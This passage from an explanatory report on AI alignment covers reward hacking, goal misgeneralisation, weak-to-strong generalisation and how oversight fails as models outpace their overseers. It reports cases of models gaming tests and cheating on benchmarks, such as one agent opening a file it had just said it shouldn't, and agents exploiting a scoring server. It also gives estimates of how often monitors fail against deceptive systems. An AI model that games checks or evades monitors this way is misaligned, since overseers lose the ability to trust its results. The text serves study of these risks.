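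The sceptics' argument is a good one about hidden ability, but a weaker one about the overhang as defined here, which also depends on what feedback has evaluated. A program that tests an agent's code exercises the agent's coding ability and evaluates the code. It doesn't evaluate whether the agent should have deleted a colleague's file to make the tests pass, unless somebody wrote a test for that. Heavy reinforcement learning can therefore leave less of a model's ability hidden while widening the range of things the model does without feedback on its conduct.

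### When the overseer can't tell good work from bad

When a rater can't judge the work, her feedback rewards what looks good to her. Suppose she compares two programs, one sound and the other neater but with a subtle fault. She picks the sound program if she finds the fault and the neater one if she doesn't. If she finds 60 per cent of the faults, a reward model fitted to her choices scores sound programs about 0.4 higher than faulty ones. If the programs get longer and she finds only 20 per cent, it scores the faulty ones about 1.4 higher, even though her opinion of faults hasn't changed. Collecting more comparisons only makes the estimate of this wrong difference more precise, and reinforcement learning then trains the model towards neat, faulty programs.

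Redwood Research notes that one way to postpone this problem is to have a person spend a week checking what an agent did in five minutes. This works for a sample of cases, as long as a week is enough to check each one.

Another hope is that a capable model will learn the right lesson from a poor teacher. Burns and colleagues tested this in 2023 with a small model standing in for the human overseer. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes their procedure. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They trained a large model on those labels and, for comparison, another copy of the large model on correct ones. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

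PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

"Student" is the large model's score after training on the weak labels, and "ceiling" is its score after training on the correct ones. A PGR of 0 means the student only matched its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it scored as well as it would have with correct labels.

Students often did better than their teachers but fell short of the ceiling. A student can beat its teacher when it already has some grasp of the task and the teacher's errors follow no pattern it can easily learn. Burns and colleagues improved the results by also training the student to be confident in its own predictions. This is useful if those predictions are right, but with values it means trusting whatever leanings the student acquired in pretraining.

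Much of the success in these experiments may come from what the student already knew. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) gives results for an Olmo model with 1 billion parameters that taught one with 13 billion. Averaged over five sets of multiple-choice questions, the teacher scored 43.1 per cent. The student scored 73.8 before any teaching, 74.7 after training on the teacher's labels and 81.2 after training on the correct ones. The student recovered 83 per cent of the gap if it is measured from the teacher's score, as in the formula, but 12 per cent if it is measured from the student's own starting score.

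Uzunoğlu and colleagues did much better by discarding labels that were probably wrong. They identified these labels with a small network trained on the teacher's internal activity to predict whether its answer was correct. The 13-billion-parameter student then scored 80.9. In mathematics, a teacher that solved about 4 per cent of a set of competition problems raised a student's score from 18.9 to 26.6 per cent, while correct answers would have raised it to 27.4.

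Training the filter required questions with known answers. The filter also worked on new questions in the same format, but it got worse when the format changed, for instance from multiple choice to chess puzzles. To filter judgements about conduct, a developer would have to train on cases where people can tell which judgement is right, then rely on the filter in cases where they can't, which is a bigger shift than a change in question format.

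In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, AI agents worked on the weak-to-strong problem. Two human researchers first spent seven days improving four promising methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23 on a pair of small Qwen models. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached 0.97. A server scored the agents' attempts, and Anthropic reported that they sometimes exploited the scoring in ways the company had not expected. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the gains vanished in production. The experiment shows that agents can make rapid progress on oversight when someone can score their results, but an overseer who can't judge the work can't provide those scores.

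### How oversight fares as the ability gap grows

In weak-to-strong experiments, the student does not try to fool its teacher, but Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied models that do try to fool their overseer. They had language models of varying strength play four games in which one side tries to get past an overseer, and rated each model on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player with a 400-point lead wins about ten games in eleven. From the results, they estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points ahead of the overseer in general ability.

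| Game | The overseer's job | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is the secret killer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping | 9.4% |

The estimates fall further for stronger systems. Debate holds up best because judges improved with general ability, while debaters' success against them stayed about the same. In the coding game, attackers improved a lot with general ability and overseers very little.

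These figures already allow for nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Splitting the gap makes each check easier, but every check has to succeed. Suppose the final system is 800 points ahead of the first overseer, the game favours overseers by 400 points, and general ability helps both sides equally. With a single check, the overseer is 400 points behind and has a 9 per cent chance of success. With two checks, each has a 50 per cent chance, so both succeed 25 per cent of the time. With four, each succeeds 76 per cent of the time, and all four succeed 33 per cent of the time. With eight, the overall chance drops to 27 per cent because more checks have to succeed.

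The percentages come from curves fitted to the games and are not estimates of rates in real deployments. In the coding game, even the strongest attackers did not clearly win more than half the time against the weakest overseers. Stronger attackers did better mostly because more of their planted faults worked, and the faults were no better hidden. The attackers also had instructions to win. A model that writes a faulty program by accident is easier to oversee in one respect, because it isn't trying to hide the fault, but its overseer may not be looking for one.

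### New abilities, old values

The problem for value learning is that feedback on a model's new abilities is missing or wrong. Suppose someone at the kitchen equipment wholesaler finds instructions online that get the assistant to write and run its own programs over the whole customer database. The model hasn't changed, but it can now work out which customers pay fastest when a reminder mentions legal action, and send that reminder to all of them within hours. Whatever it learned about treating customers came from raters who compared single drafts.

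The person who found the instructions keeps them if they bring in money. This selects for instructions that bring out the ability, but it doesn't teach the model which customers to leave alone. Light tuning has a similar gap. A few hundred examples of well-written database programs can bring out the skill of writing them, even if no example shows a case where the right thing was to stop and ask.

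The remedy depends on why the feedback failed. If raters never saw the assistant write to hundreds of customers at once, the developer can elicit that behaviour before release and have the raters judge it, which moves the behaviour from the overhang into F. If raters saw the programs but couldn't understand them, more ratings from the same people will reinforce their mistakes. The developer then needs better overseers, or tools that make the work easier to check.

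A developer also has to do this faster than new abilities arrive. The most detailed public evidence on the pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised it. Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores showed improvement 1.9 times as fast (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research, but called that number very uncertain.

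Outsiders can check only part of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. He agreed that AI was speeding up the research but thought it hard to say by how much. Public data provide some support. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures, driven by reasoning models.

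METR said its estimate might be too high because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and because progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Since the index covers easy-to-check tasks, a doubling on it also doesn't imply that anyone has become better at judging tasks that are harder to check.

If a developer needs three months to collect and apply feedback on a new ability, its models keep gaining other abilities in the meantime. At twice the previous pace of progress, they gain as much in those three months as they used to gain in six. AI overseers can shorten the delay, and developers already use them widely. But an overseer that people have had time to test is usually an older model. At the new pace, a three-month-old overseer is as far behind the model it judges as a six-month-old one used to be.

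## Why does a small error in learned values matter more as the optimiser gets stronger?

An overseer that has fallen behind the model it judges will make mistakes, and a reward model fitted to its judgements will reproduce them. If the misjudged behaviour is rare, these mistakes hardly affect the reward model's average error. But an optimiser searches for whatever scores highest, and overrated behaviour scores higher than it should, so the optimiser can come across it more often than the raters did.

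### One bad action in a thousand

Suppose an assistant chooses among actions drawn from the same distribution as its reward model's training data. The reward model scores every action correctly except one, which turns up with probability 0.001. It gives that action a reward of 1.1, but the true reward is −1. The other actions' true rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average error is 0.001 × 2.1 = 0.0021, which most developers would accept.

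The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which draws n candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose each draw has a 0.001 chance of producing a bad action that scores above 1, and no other action scores above 1. Best-of-n sampling then selects the bad action whenever it is among the candidates, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999<sup>n</sup>.

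| Candidates drawn | Chance of choosing the bad action | Average learned score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.06 | −0.26 |
| 10,000 | more than 99.9% | 1.10 | −1.00 |

The reward model is the same in every row. A little optimisation helps a lot, raising the true reward to a peak of about 0.91 with 22 candidates. Beyond that, the true reward falls while the learned score keeps rising. With 10,000 candidates, the assistant almost always takes the bad action, for a regret of 2, the largest possible.

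If a reward model misjudges one action in 1,000, a developer who checks 1,000 random actions has a 37 per cent chance of missing the error, while a search through 10,000 candidates almost always finds it.

This pattern is an example of Goodhart's law, usually put as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Reinforcement learning produces the pattern more gradually, by making high-scoring behaviour more common at each step. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes strong optimisation as pushing a model towards outputs that were scarce in the evaluator's training data, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score.

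Because best-of-n needs no training, a customer with a scoring program can optimise much harder than the developer ever did.

### What a small average error guarantees

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) ask when a reward model with a low average error is safe to optimise. They scale regret from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst, and measure error as a fraction of the range of the true reward. They call a data distribution safe, for a given error ε and regret L, if every reward model with an average error of at most ε on that data leads to a regret below L. They assume training finds a policy that is optimal under the reward model.

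Their positive result requires the data to give every action in every situation some probability above zero. Then a small enough error does guarantee low regret. It is sufficient that

ε < (1 − γ)/√2 × (range of J / range of R) × (smallest probability in the data) × L

Here γ is the weight on later rewards, the range of J is the gap in total reward between the best and worst policies, and the range of R is the gap between the highest and lowest single rewards. The bound is within a factor of √2 of the best possible.

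For a single decision with no later consequences, γ is 0 and the two ranges are equal. Suppose a request has a million possible replies, which is far fewer than real requests have. The rarest reply has a probability of at most one in a million, so this bound guarantees a regret below 0.1 only if the average error is below about 7 in 100 million.

The negative result starts with a fixed error. Suppose a developer accepts an average error of 1 per cent, and all the behaviour of some high-regret policy makes up less than 1 per cent of the data. A reward model could give that behaviour the maximum reward and match the true reward everywhere else. Its average error would still be below 1 per cent, but no policy would score higher than the high-regret one. If there are more than 100 high-regret policies and no two share any behaviour, then the behaviour of at least one must make up less than 1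 per cent of whatever data the developer collects, so no data distribution is safe.

In a summary of the work, Lukas Fluri argues that chatbots may well meet these conditions. A harmful answer can be written in countless styles, including one that replaces every space with a cat emoji. A reward model may have learned to penalise the common styles but still give a high score to one that was rare in its training data.

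Regularisation, which usually penalises moving too far from the starting model (the reference policy), helps. Fluri and colleagues prove that with full coverage and a small enough error, the trained policy has less regret than the reference policy, unless the reference policy was already the best choice under the true reward and the penalty together. For a fixed error, though, high regret remains possible when the worst behaviour is rare enough in the data, and how rare it has to be depends on the strength of the penalty. They prove a similar result for the standard training method, which penalises KL divergence from the reference policy. High regret can occur there if every request has at least one bad reply that the reference policy is sufficiently unlikely to give.

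The earlier example shows why. With a KL penalty of weight β, the best policy chooses each action with probability

π(a) ∝ π<sub>ref</sub>(a) × exp(r̂(a)/β)

where π<sub>ref</sub> is the reference policy and r̂ is the learned reward. If β is 0.1, the assistant takes the bad action 2.6 per cent of the time. If β is 0.02, it does so 88 per cent of the time. Now suppose the reward model scores the bad action at 2 instead of 1.1. The average error rises only to 0.003, but the assistant takes the bad action more than 99 per cent of the time even with the stronger penalty. Regularisation protects well against slight overestimates of rare actions and badly against large ones.

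These are worst-case theorems. A distribution counts as unsafe if a single harmful reward model fits it, however unlikely training is to produce that model. Fluri notes that deep learning often does much better than the worst case, and describes the results as weak evidence that current methods are not ready for high-stakes use. The theorems show that a low test error does not guarantee safety, but not how often reward models fail.

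### Why true reward rises before it falls

Best-of-n gets worse because of a highly unusual action, but Goodhart's law can apply without one. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain this geometrically in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. Every policy is then a point, and the possible points fill a solid shape with flat faces. A reward function is a direction in this space, so the difference between the learned reward and the true one is an angle. Training moves the policy in the direction of the learned reward. If the angle is less than 90 degrees, true reward also rises until the policy reaches a face. After that, the policy can only move along the face, which may reduce true reward.

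Take replies that can contain up to 1 unit of useful content and up to 4 units of padding. Readers mildly dislike padding, but raters took it for effort:

true reward = content − 0.2 × padding

learned reward = content + 0.5 × padding

The fastest way to raise the learned reward is to add half a unit of padding with each unit of content, and this raises the true reward to 0.9. Once there is no more content to add, the optimiser can only score higher by adding padding, which raises the learned reward from 1.25 to 3 but lowers the true reward to 0.2.

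Karwowski and colleagues tested many pairs of true and proxy rewards in small simulated worlds. In 19.3 per cent of their experiments, true reward rose and then fell as the proxy was optimised harder, so maximising an imperfect proxy often doesn't cause a drop. Drops were less likely when the angle between the two rewards was small, and the geometry explains why they become more likely with more optimisation.

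An earlier study, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), varied the agent's capability directly. It used nine flawed proxy rewards to train agents to control traffic, set pandemic restrictions, dose insulin and play the Atari game Riverraid. It made the agents more capable by giving them larger networks, longer training, finer control over actions and more accurate observations. With five of the nine proxies, true reward fell as capability rose, and with four of those five it fell sharply once capability passed a threshold.

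In one traffic task, the aim was short commutes, but the proxy was average speed. Agents with small networks merged a car onto the highway, which slowed the traffic a little. Agents with larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, so the highway traffic sped up and average speed rose, but the passengers on the ramp never reached their destinations. Extrapolating from the small networks would not have predicted this behaviour.

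In Riverraid, by contrast, the larger agents generally flew better and scored more points in the actual game when trained on a proxy that rewarded long survival and little shooting. A stronger optimiser does damage only when it can score higher by exploiting a flaw in the reward than by doing the task as intended.

### Do stronger language models exploit flawed rewards more?

Reward hacking means exploiting a flawed reward to get a high score without doing the intended task. Pan and colleagues' agents did not understand the purpose of a commute, but a modern language model can usually work out what a user wants. That understanding could make it less likely to exploit a flawed reward, or better at doing so.

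Language models trained on a flawed reward still show the familiar pattern in which the true score rises and then falls while the proxy score climbs. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model against an incomplete set of tests with three loopholes. Its score on those tests climbed to 0.86. On the complete tests, which were not used in training, its score peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then collapsed to 0.12.

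One loophole let the model return an object that counts as equal to anything, so every comparison with the right answer succeeded. Early on, the model's reasoning usually treated such a trick as a correct solution. By step 200, its reasoning in 74 per cent of cases acknowledged that the answer was wrong, up from 11 per cent at step 40. Understanding the task didn't stop the model from exploiting the tests, because training rewarded only passing them.

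Tests of finished models instead measure whether the habit carries over to tasks the model is not currently being trained on. In these tests, the habit has a mixed relation with capability.

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models from 2024 and 2025 multi-step tasks with natural shortcuts, such as a stray file containing the answers. DeepSeek-V3 took a shortcut in 0.6 per cent of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9 per cent. The two share a base model, which DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning to produce R1-Zero. Their post-training also differed in other ways, so the comparison is strong evidence about the effect of post-training as a whole and weaker evidence about reinforcement learning alone. When Thaman made the tasks harder to complete honestly, without adding shortcuts, the rate rose for all 13 models. OpenAI's o3 went from 11.8 to 19.6 per cent, and Claude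 Opus 4.5 from 0 to 1.2, though an increase that small could be chance.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite relation with capability. Coding agents built whole programs, from a JSON parser to an operating system, with access to tests of each separate feature. Hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. Nearly every agent passed the visible tests, and stronger models had a smaller gap between visible and hidden results. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size. Zhao and colleagues call the gap reward hacking, but some of it must be ordinary failure to make the parts of a large program work together. It also includes blatant cases of hacking, such as a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs.

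More recent models vary widely in how often they cheat. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine agents difficult work and planted a way to cheat. Overall cheating rates ranged from 11 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78 per cent for Grok 4.7. In one case, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's protein designs, then opened the file in its next step. Phan and colleagues also report that earlier models cheated less on matched tasks, even when they found the opportunity. AISI, by contrast, saw no clear trend with capability in its cybersecurity evaluations, where every model it analysed sometimes tried to cheat.

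The newest results suggest that cheating rates are falling, at least for two companies. Gray Swan, a security startup, published its own measurements in December 2026. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, GPT-6.2 Astra had a cheating rate of 0.8 per cent across 25 scenarios, while Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both had a rate of 4.1 per cent. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

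On CheatBench, the earlier GPT-6 Astra scored 47 per cent and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46. Gray Swan's scenarios seem to produce less cheating, since Opus 5.5 also cheated less on them (4.1 per cent, against 11 on CheatBench). But that difference is much smaller than the drop for the two updated models, which suggests that their developers reduced cheating between versions.

Since 2022, capability alone has stopped predicting reward hacking. Which company trained the model, and how, now seems to matter more. This is good news, because developers can do something about it. However, Phan and colleagues point out that a low rate of reward hacking shows only that an agent passed up the opportunities they had planted. Even at a rate of 0.8 per cent, an agent that meets 100 independent chances to cheat has a 55 per cent chance of taking at least one.

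### Stopping early

If true reward rises before it falls, a developer could stop training at the peak. Karwowski and colleagues worked out a rule for when to stop, which needs an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the learned reward and the true one. Training should stop when the learned reward gained per unit of change in behaviour falls below sin(θ) times the size of the learned reward. The rule prevented the drop in true reward in all their experiments.

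In the padding example, the learned reward rises by about 1.12 per unit of change at first, then by 0.5 once only padding is left. The true angle is about 38 degrees. A developer who knows this stops when the rate falls below 0.69, which is where true reward peaks. A developer who thinks the angle is at most 20 degrees waits for the rate to fall below 0.38, which never happens, so she trains to 4 units of padding.

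Caution also loses reward. Suppose readers slightly like padding after all, so that true reward is content plus 0.1 × padding. The developer who allows for 38 degrees stops at a true reward of 1.05 when she could have reached 1.4. Across the experiments, stopping early lost an average of 10 to 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the environment.

A developer can estimate the angle, or watch for the peak, if she has a trustworthy way to measure true reward. Beigi and colleagues could see from the complete tests that step 100 was the time to stop. Complete tests may not exist for very long programs, or for judgements about how to treat a customer. Stopping also doesn't repair a model that has already learned to exploit its reward. When Beigi and colleagues switched their model to the complete tests, its hacking rate fell from 40 per cent to 3 per cent. When they switched back to the flawed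 tests, sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

### Better reward models

Improving the reward helps. Karwowski and colleagues cite work by Gao and others in which true reward fell less steeply with larger reward models and more training data. Thaman cut shortcuts from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent of cases by protecting files and checking steps more strictly, with no significant loss of successful work.

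The reward model has to improve as fast as the optimiser gets stronger. In the best-of-n example, suppose 0.001 is the total probability that a candidate is one of many overrated actions, and new data correct nine-tenths of them, reducing the probability to 0.0001. A tenfold increase in search cancels this gain, because an assistant that draws 10,000 candidates now picks a bad action 63 per cent of the time, the same as with 1,000 candidates before the correction.

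Fixing only some of the flaws in a reward can also push the optimiser towards those that remain. Beigi and colleagues took a model that was already hacking and closed two of its three loopholes. At least 85 per cent of its remaining hacks then used the one still open. A reward model that works for one agent may also fail for another. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues reused learned reward models to train new agents from scratch and found that the reward models could fail. This is probably because the original data covered the original agent's mistakes, and a new agent makes different ones.

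Scale and better rewards seem to work best together. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, the largest model with the improved reward had the lowest hacking rate, though this was still 11.9 per cent.

### Distrusting uncertain rewards

A reward model that estimated its own uncertainty could help steer the optimiser away from actions where the reward is unreliable. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reduces an action's weight in training when either of two measures is large. The first is the spread between several copies of the agent's value estimate that start from different random settings, which indicates how uncertain the agent is about the action. The second is the spread between annotators' ratings, which indicates how contested the action is. The method cut reward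 hacking by up to 93.6 per cent in tests on grid worlds and simulated robots, with simulated annotators.

Suppose five estimates of the rare bad action are −0.9, 0.1, 1.1, 2.1 and 3.1. Their average is 1.1, the same mistaken score as before, but the method would discount it because the estimates clearly disagree. The method suits the kind of error that Fluri and colleagues' theorems rely on, since estimates tend to diverge where data are scarce.

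Singha's method assumes that the reward error is bounded by a function of the measured uncertainty. That assumption fails if the estimates agree on a wrong value, such as when all five are 1.1. Raters who all miss the same subtle fault in a neat program will agree with one another, and estimates trained on their ratings will agree too. The optimiser then pursues a wrong score that has low measured uncertainty, and adding more estimates trained on the same ratings would not reveal the fault.

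## Why can a system keep its skills in a new setting and lose the intended goal?

An optimiser can exploit a faulty reward, but a system can also learn the wrong goal from feedback that was always correct, as the travel assistant could from its 1,000 hotel bookings. How well the assistant does in the next city depends partly on what that city is like.

### What a guarantee has to assume

Most guarantees in statistical learning theory assume that a system will meet cases from the same distribution as its training data. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out what remains when that assumption fails. They considered a rule that sorts inputs into two classes, such as a spam filter that learns from one person's email and then goes to work on somebody else's. Leaving aside a term for sampling error, which shrinks as data accumulate,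 they proved that

error in the new setting ≤ error in the old setting + ½d + λ

The error in the old setting is the share of cases that the rule gets wrong there, which a developer can measure.

The second term, ½d, measures how much the two settings differ, counting only differences that matter to the rules the system could have learned. For each pair of those rules, the gap is the difference between how often they disagree in the old setting and how often they disagree in the new one, and ½d is the largest such gap. If the only candidates are "cheapest hotel" and "nearest hotel", they never disagree in the first city. In a city where every cheap hotel is out by the airport, they always disagree, so ½d is 1. The bound then allows the assistant to be wrong every time, as it would be if it had learned to minimise price.

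A developer can estimate d without labels, because they can see that two rules disagree without knowing which is right. One way is to train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. The more accurate the classifier is, the larger d is.

The last term, λ, is the lowest total error, adding the old and new settings together, that any single rule can achieve. Suppose 3 in 10 of the assistant's payment reminders contain a guessed amount. In chat, raters are right to accept these drafts, because a person will check the figure before sending the reminder. In a mailbox, accepting them is a mistake, because the reminder goes straight to the customer. The drafts are the same in both settings, so d is 0. But a rule that looks only at the draft must be wrong about the guessed amounts in one of the settings, so λ is 0.3. A rule that was perfect in chat will be wrong about 30 per cent of drafts in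 the mailbox.

The developer cannot find this out from chat data, because λ depends on the right answers in the mailbox. In *A survey on domain adaptation theory*, Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020) note that most of the bounds they review contain a term like λ that cannot be estimated from the data assumed to be available. They also list several proofs that learning can be impossible for a system that gets only unlabelled examples from the new setting.

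So anyone who expects good behaviour to carry over is assuming that λ is small. That is often reasonable. For example, people largely agree about what counts as spam. The bound is also an upper limit, so a system may do much better. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) points out that λ is usually intractable to compute and makes the bound loose in many cases. A few labels from the new setting are especially useful because they provide evidence about λ that the old setting cannot.

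### Getting stuck and going the wrong way

The bound counts mistakes without regard to their kind. For an agent that acts, the kind matters a great deal.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know in advance. During training, an expert player always took the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. When they replaced the expert with a player that took a wrong order, the agent still moved expertly around the obstacles, but it followed that player to one wrong sphere after another, losing reward even though it could observe its own past reward. It scored well below zero, while standing still or moving at random would usually have scored 0 or 1.

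A competent system with the wrong goal uses all its skills to pursue that goal, whereas an incompetent system can do harm only by accident. The competent system's failure is also harder to notice. If the wholesaler's assistant cannot work the invoicing software, the office manager will find out the same morning, but if it sends well-written final demands to customers who are disputing their bills, she may think it is doing its job.

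### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known experiment on goal misgeneralisation comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022). It used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. The researchers trained it for 200 million steps on 100,000 different levels, with the coin always at the far right, next to a wall. Then they moved the coin to random places. The agent still got through the levels competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

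The reward was correct in every training level, but "get the coin" and "go right" earned exactly the same reward in all of them, and going right was apparently easier to learn. An agent that hacks its reward scores well on it, whereas this agent scored badly in the new setting on the same reward it was trained with.

The researchers then made the end wall permeable, to see whether the agent wanted to reach the wall or just to keep moving right. It reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time. The agent's network also had a part that predicted future reward, the critic, and this had learned something else again. It gave its highest values to positions beside the wall, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference. One training run with a correct reward had therefore produced two wrong stand-ins for the goal that did not even match each other. (The agent was not completely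 indifferent to the coin, since it missed it less often than it would have missed an invisible one.)

The 100,000 levels varied in almost everything except the coin's position relative to the end, so the agent could learn from them how to handle obstacles but not which of the two goals was right. When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent went for it far more reliably.

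When more than one goal fits the training, which one a system learns depends on the learning method. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Its training had not distinguished pursuing yellow objects from pursuing lines, so a developer who wanted lines would have discovered the mistake only after the agent chose the gem.

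### A definition that does not require reading minds

We can't observe an agent's goal directly, so Shah and colleagues defined goal misgeneralisation by behaviour. They call a model capable of a task if tuning, such as prompting or light fine-tuning, can get it to do the task well quickly compared with training it from scratch. They call its behaviour consistent with a goal if it does well at that goal without tuning. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when, in the new setting, the model is capable of the intended goal but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal instead.

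Their test of capability is close to the one that defines the capability overhang. The model could be made to show either the intended behaviour or the unintended one with little effort, and feedback has not determined which it will show.

Shah and colleagues gave a harmless example with Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model. Their prompt contained ten worked arithmetic examples, each with two unknown quantities that the model had to ask the user about. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher asked "What's 6?" and then gave the right answer. It could do the sum, but it behaved as if its goal were to ask at least one question first.

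In another of their examples, an agent's growing skill caused a distribution shift. The agent earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were standing. While it was clumsy, chopping faster always earned more reward, so "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible" led to the same behaviour. As it became skilled, it cleared nearly all the trees in most of its environments, then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to hold back. When the researchers stopped trees from growing back once all were gone, the agent wiped them out permanently. The environment's rules and the reward stayed the same while the agent learned, but its own progress created a situation that its past feedback did not cover, just as optimisation can carry a language model beyond its reward model's data.

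### Training on the cases where two goals diverge

If a few levels with a moved coin can correct the agent, training should concentrate on such levels. But they are hard to find without knowing which wrong goal the agent might learn.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) define the problem formally. They call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true one. In a distinguishing level, some policy that is best for the proxy falls short on the true goal by more than a set amount C. In a proxy-distinguishing shift, distinguishing levels make up a small share α of training and a larger share β of deployment.

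They first proved that ordinary training, which aims for the best average score, can fail to distinguish the true goal from the proxy. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and training produces a policy whose average score is within ε of the best possible. If α is no larger than ε, that policy may pursue the proxy perfectly in deployment and fall short on the true goal by more than βC. For example, if 1 training level in 100 is distinguishing, an agent that pursues only the proxy loses at most 0.01 on average in training, which is easy to mistake for slightly imperfect training. If nine-tenths of deployment levels are distinguishing and C is 0.8, the same agent loses more than 0.72 on average in deployment.

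Minimax regret training replaces the fixed mixture of levels with an adversary that looks for the levels where the agent's regret is highest. Take a mouse that always runs to the top left corner of a maze because the cheese is usually there. An adversary can serve it nothing but mazes with the cheese somewhere else, so a loss that barely affected the average becomes the whole of its training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a policy within ε of the best possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best score in deployment, for any shift within the same space of levels. (This version of the theorem assumes that the agent can observe the whole level.)

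Experiments in three small maze games tested the idea. With ordinary training, agents pursued the proxy unless distinguishing levels made up at least about 10 per cent of training in two of the games, and about 1 per cent in the third. So the 2 per cent that was enough in CoinRun isn't a general rule. In the corner-cheese game, every method that sought out high-regret levels generalised correctly when 1 per cent of levels were distinguishing. The best combination, an adversary that could also edit levels and an exact calculation of regret, was robust in all three games at every positive share tested, down to 1 level in 100,000.

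Calculating regret exactly requires the best achievable score, which the researchers could compute for a maze but a developer usually doesn't know. The practical alternative was to use the highest score the agent had ever reached on a level. This failed in a game where the agent collected keys to open chests. Distinguishing levels had many keys and few chests, so the agent seldom reached a high score on them by luck, and the adversary relied on inaccurate estimates. In this game, the level-editing method did worse than ordinary training.

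The guarantee also depends on being able to train on distinguishing levels with a correct reward. An adversary might well find a strange customer dispute in which the assistant's usual polite reminder is the wrong thing to send. If the raters approve the reminder anyway, measured regret will be low and the adversary will move on to other cases.

### When no feedback tells the goals apart

For some pairs of goals, the developer may have no training case in which the two goals lead to different behavior. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about the weather from a station's readings. Its developers can check its answers about temperature and rainfall, but they have no measurement of sunshine. They want it to be honest, meaning that it reports what it believes, but it might instead learn to give whatever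 answer people would judge to be true.

If the developers judge correctly every time during training, the two goals produce the same answers. They produce different answers on questions where the system knows something its judges don't. Friedl and colleagues proved that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is perfect. In Soares's rescue case, a better-informed rater would have avoided the operator's mistake, but here the raters make no mistakes.

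The theorem rules out certainty, but it does not establish how often training would produce an honest system anyway. It also does not cover methods that use a model's internal activity as well as its behaviour.

### How good is the evidence?

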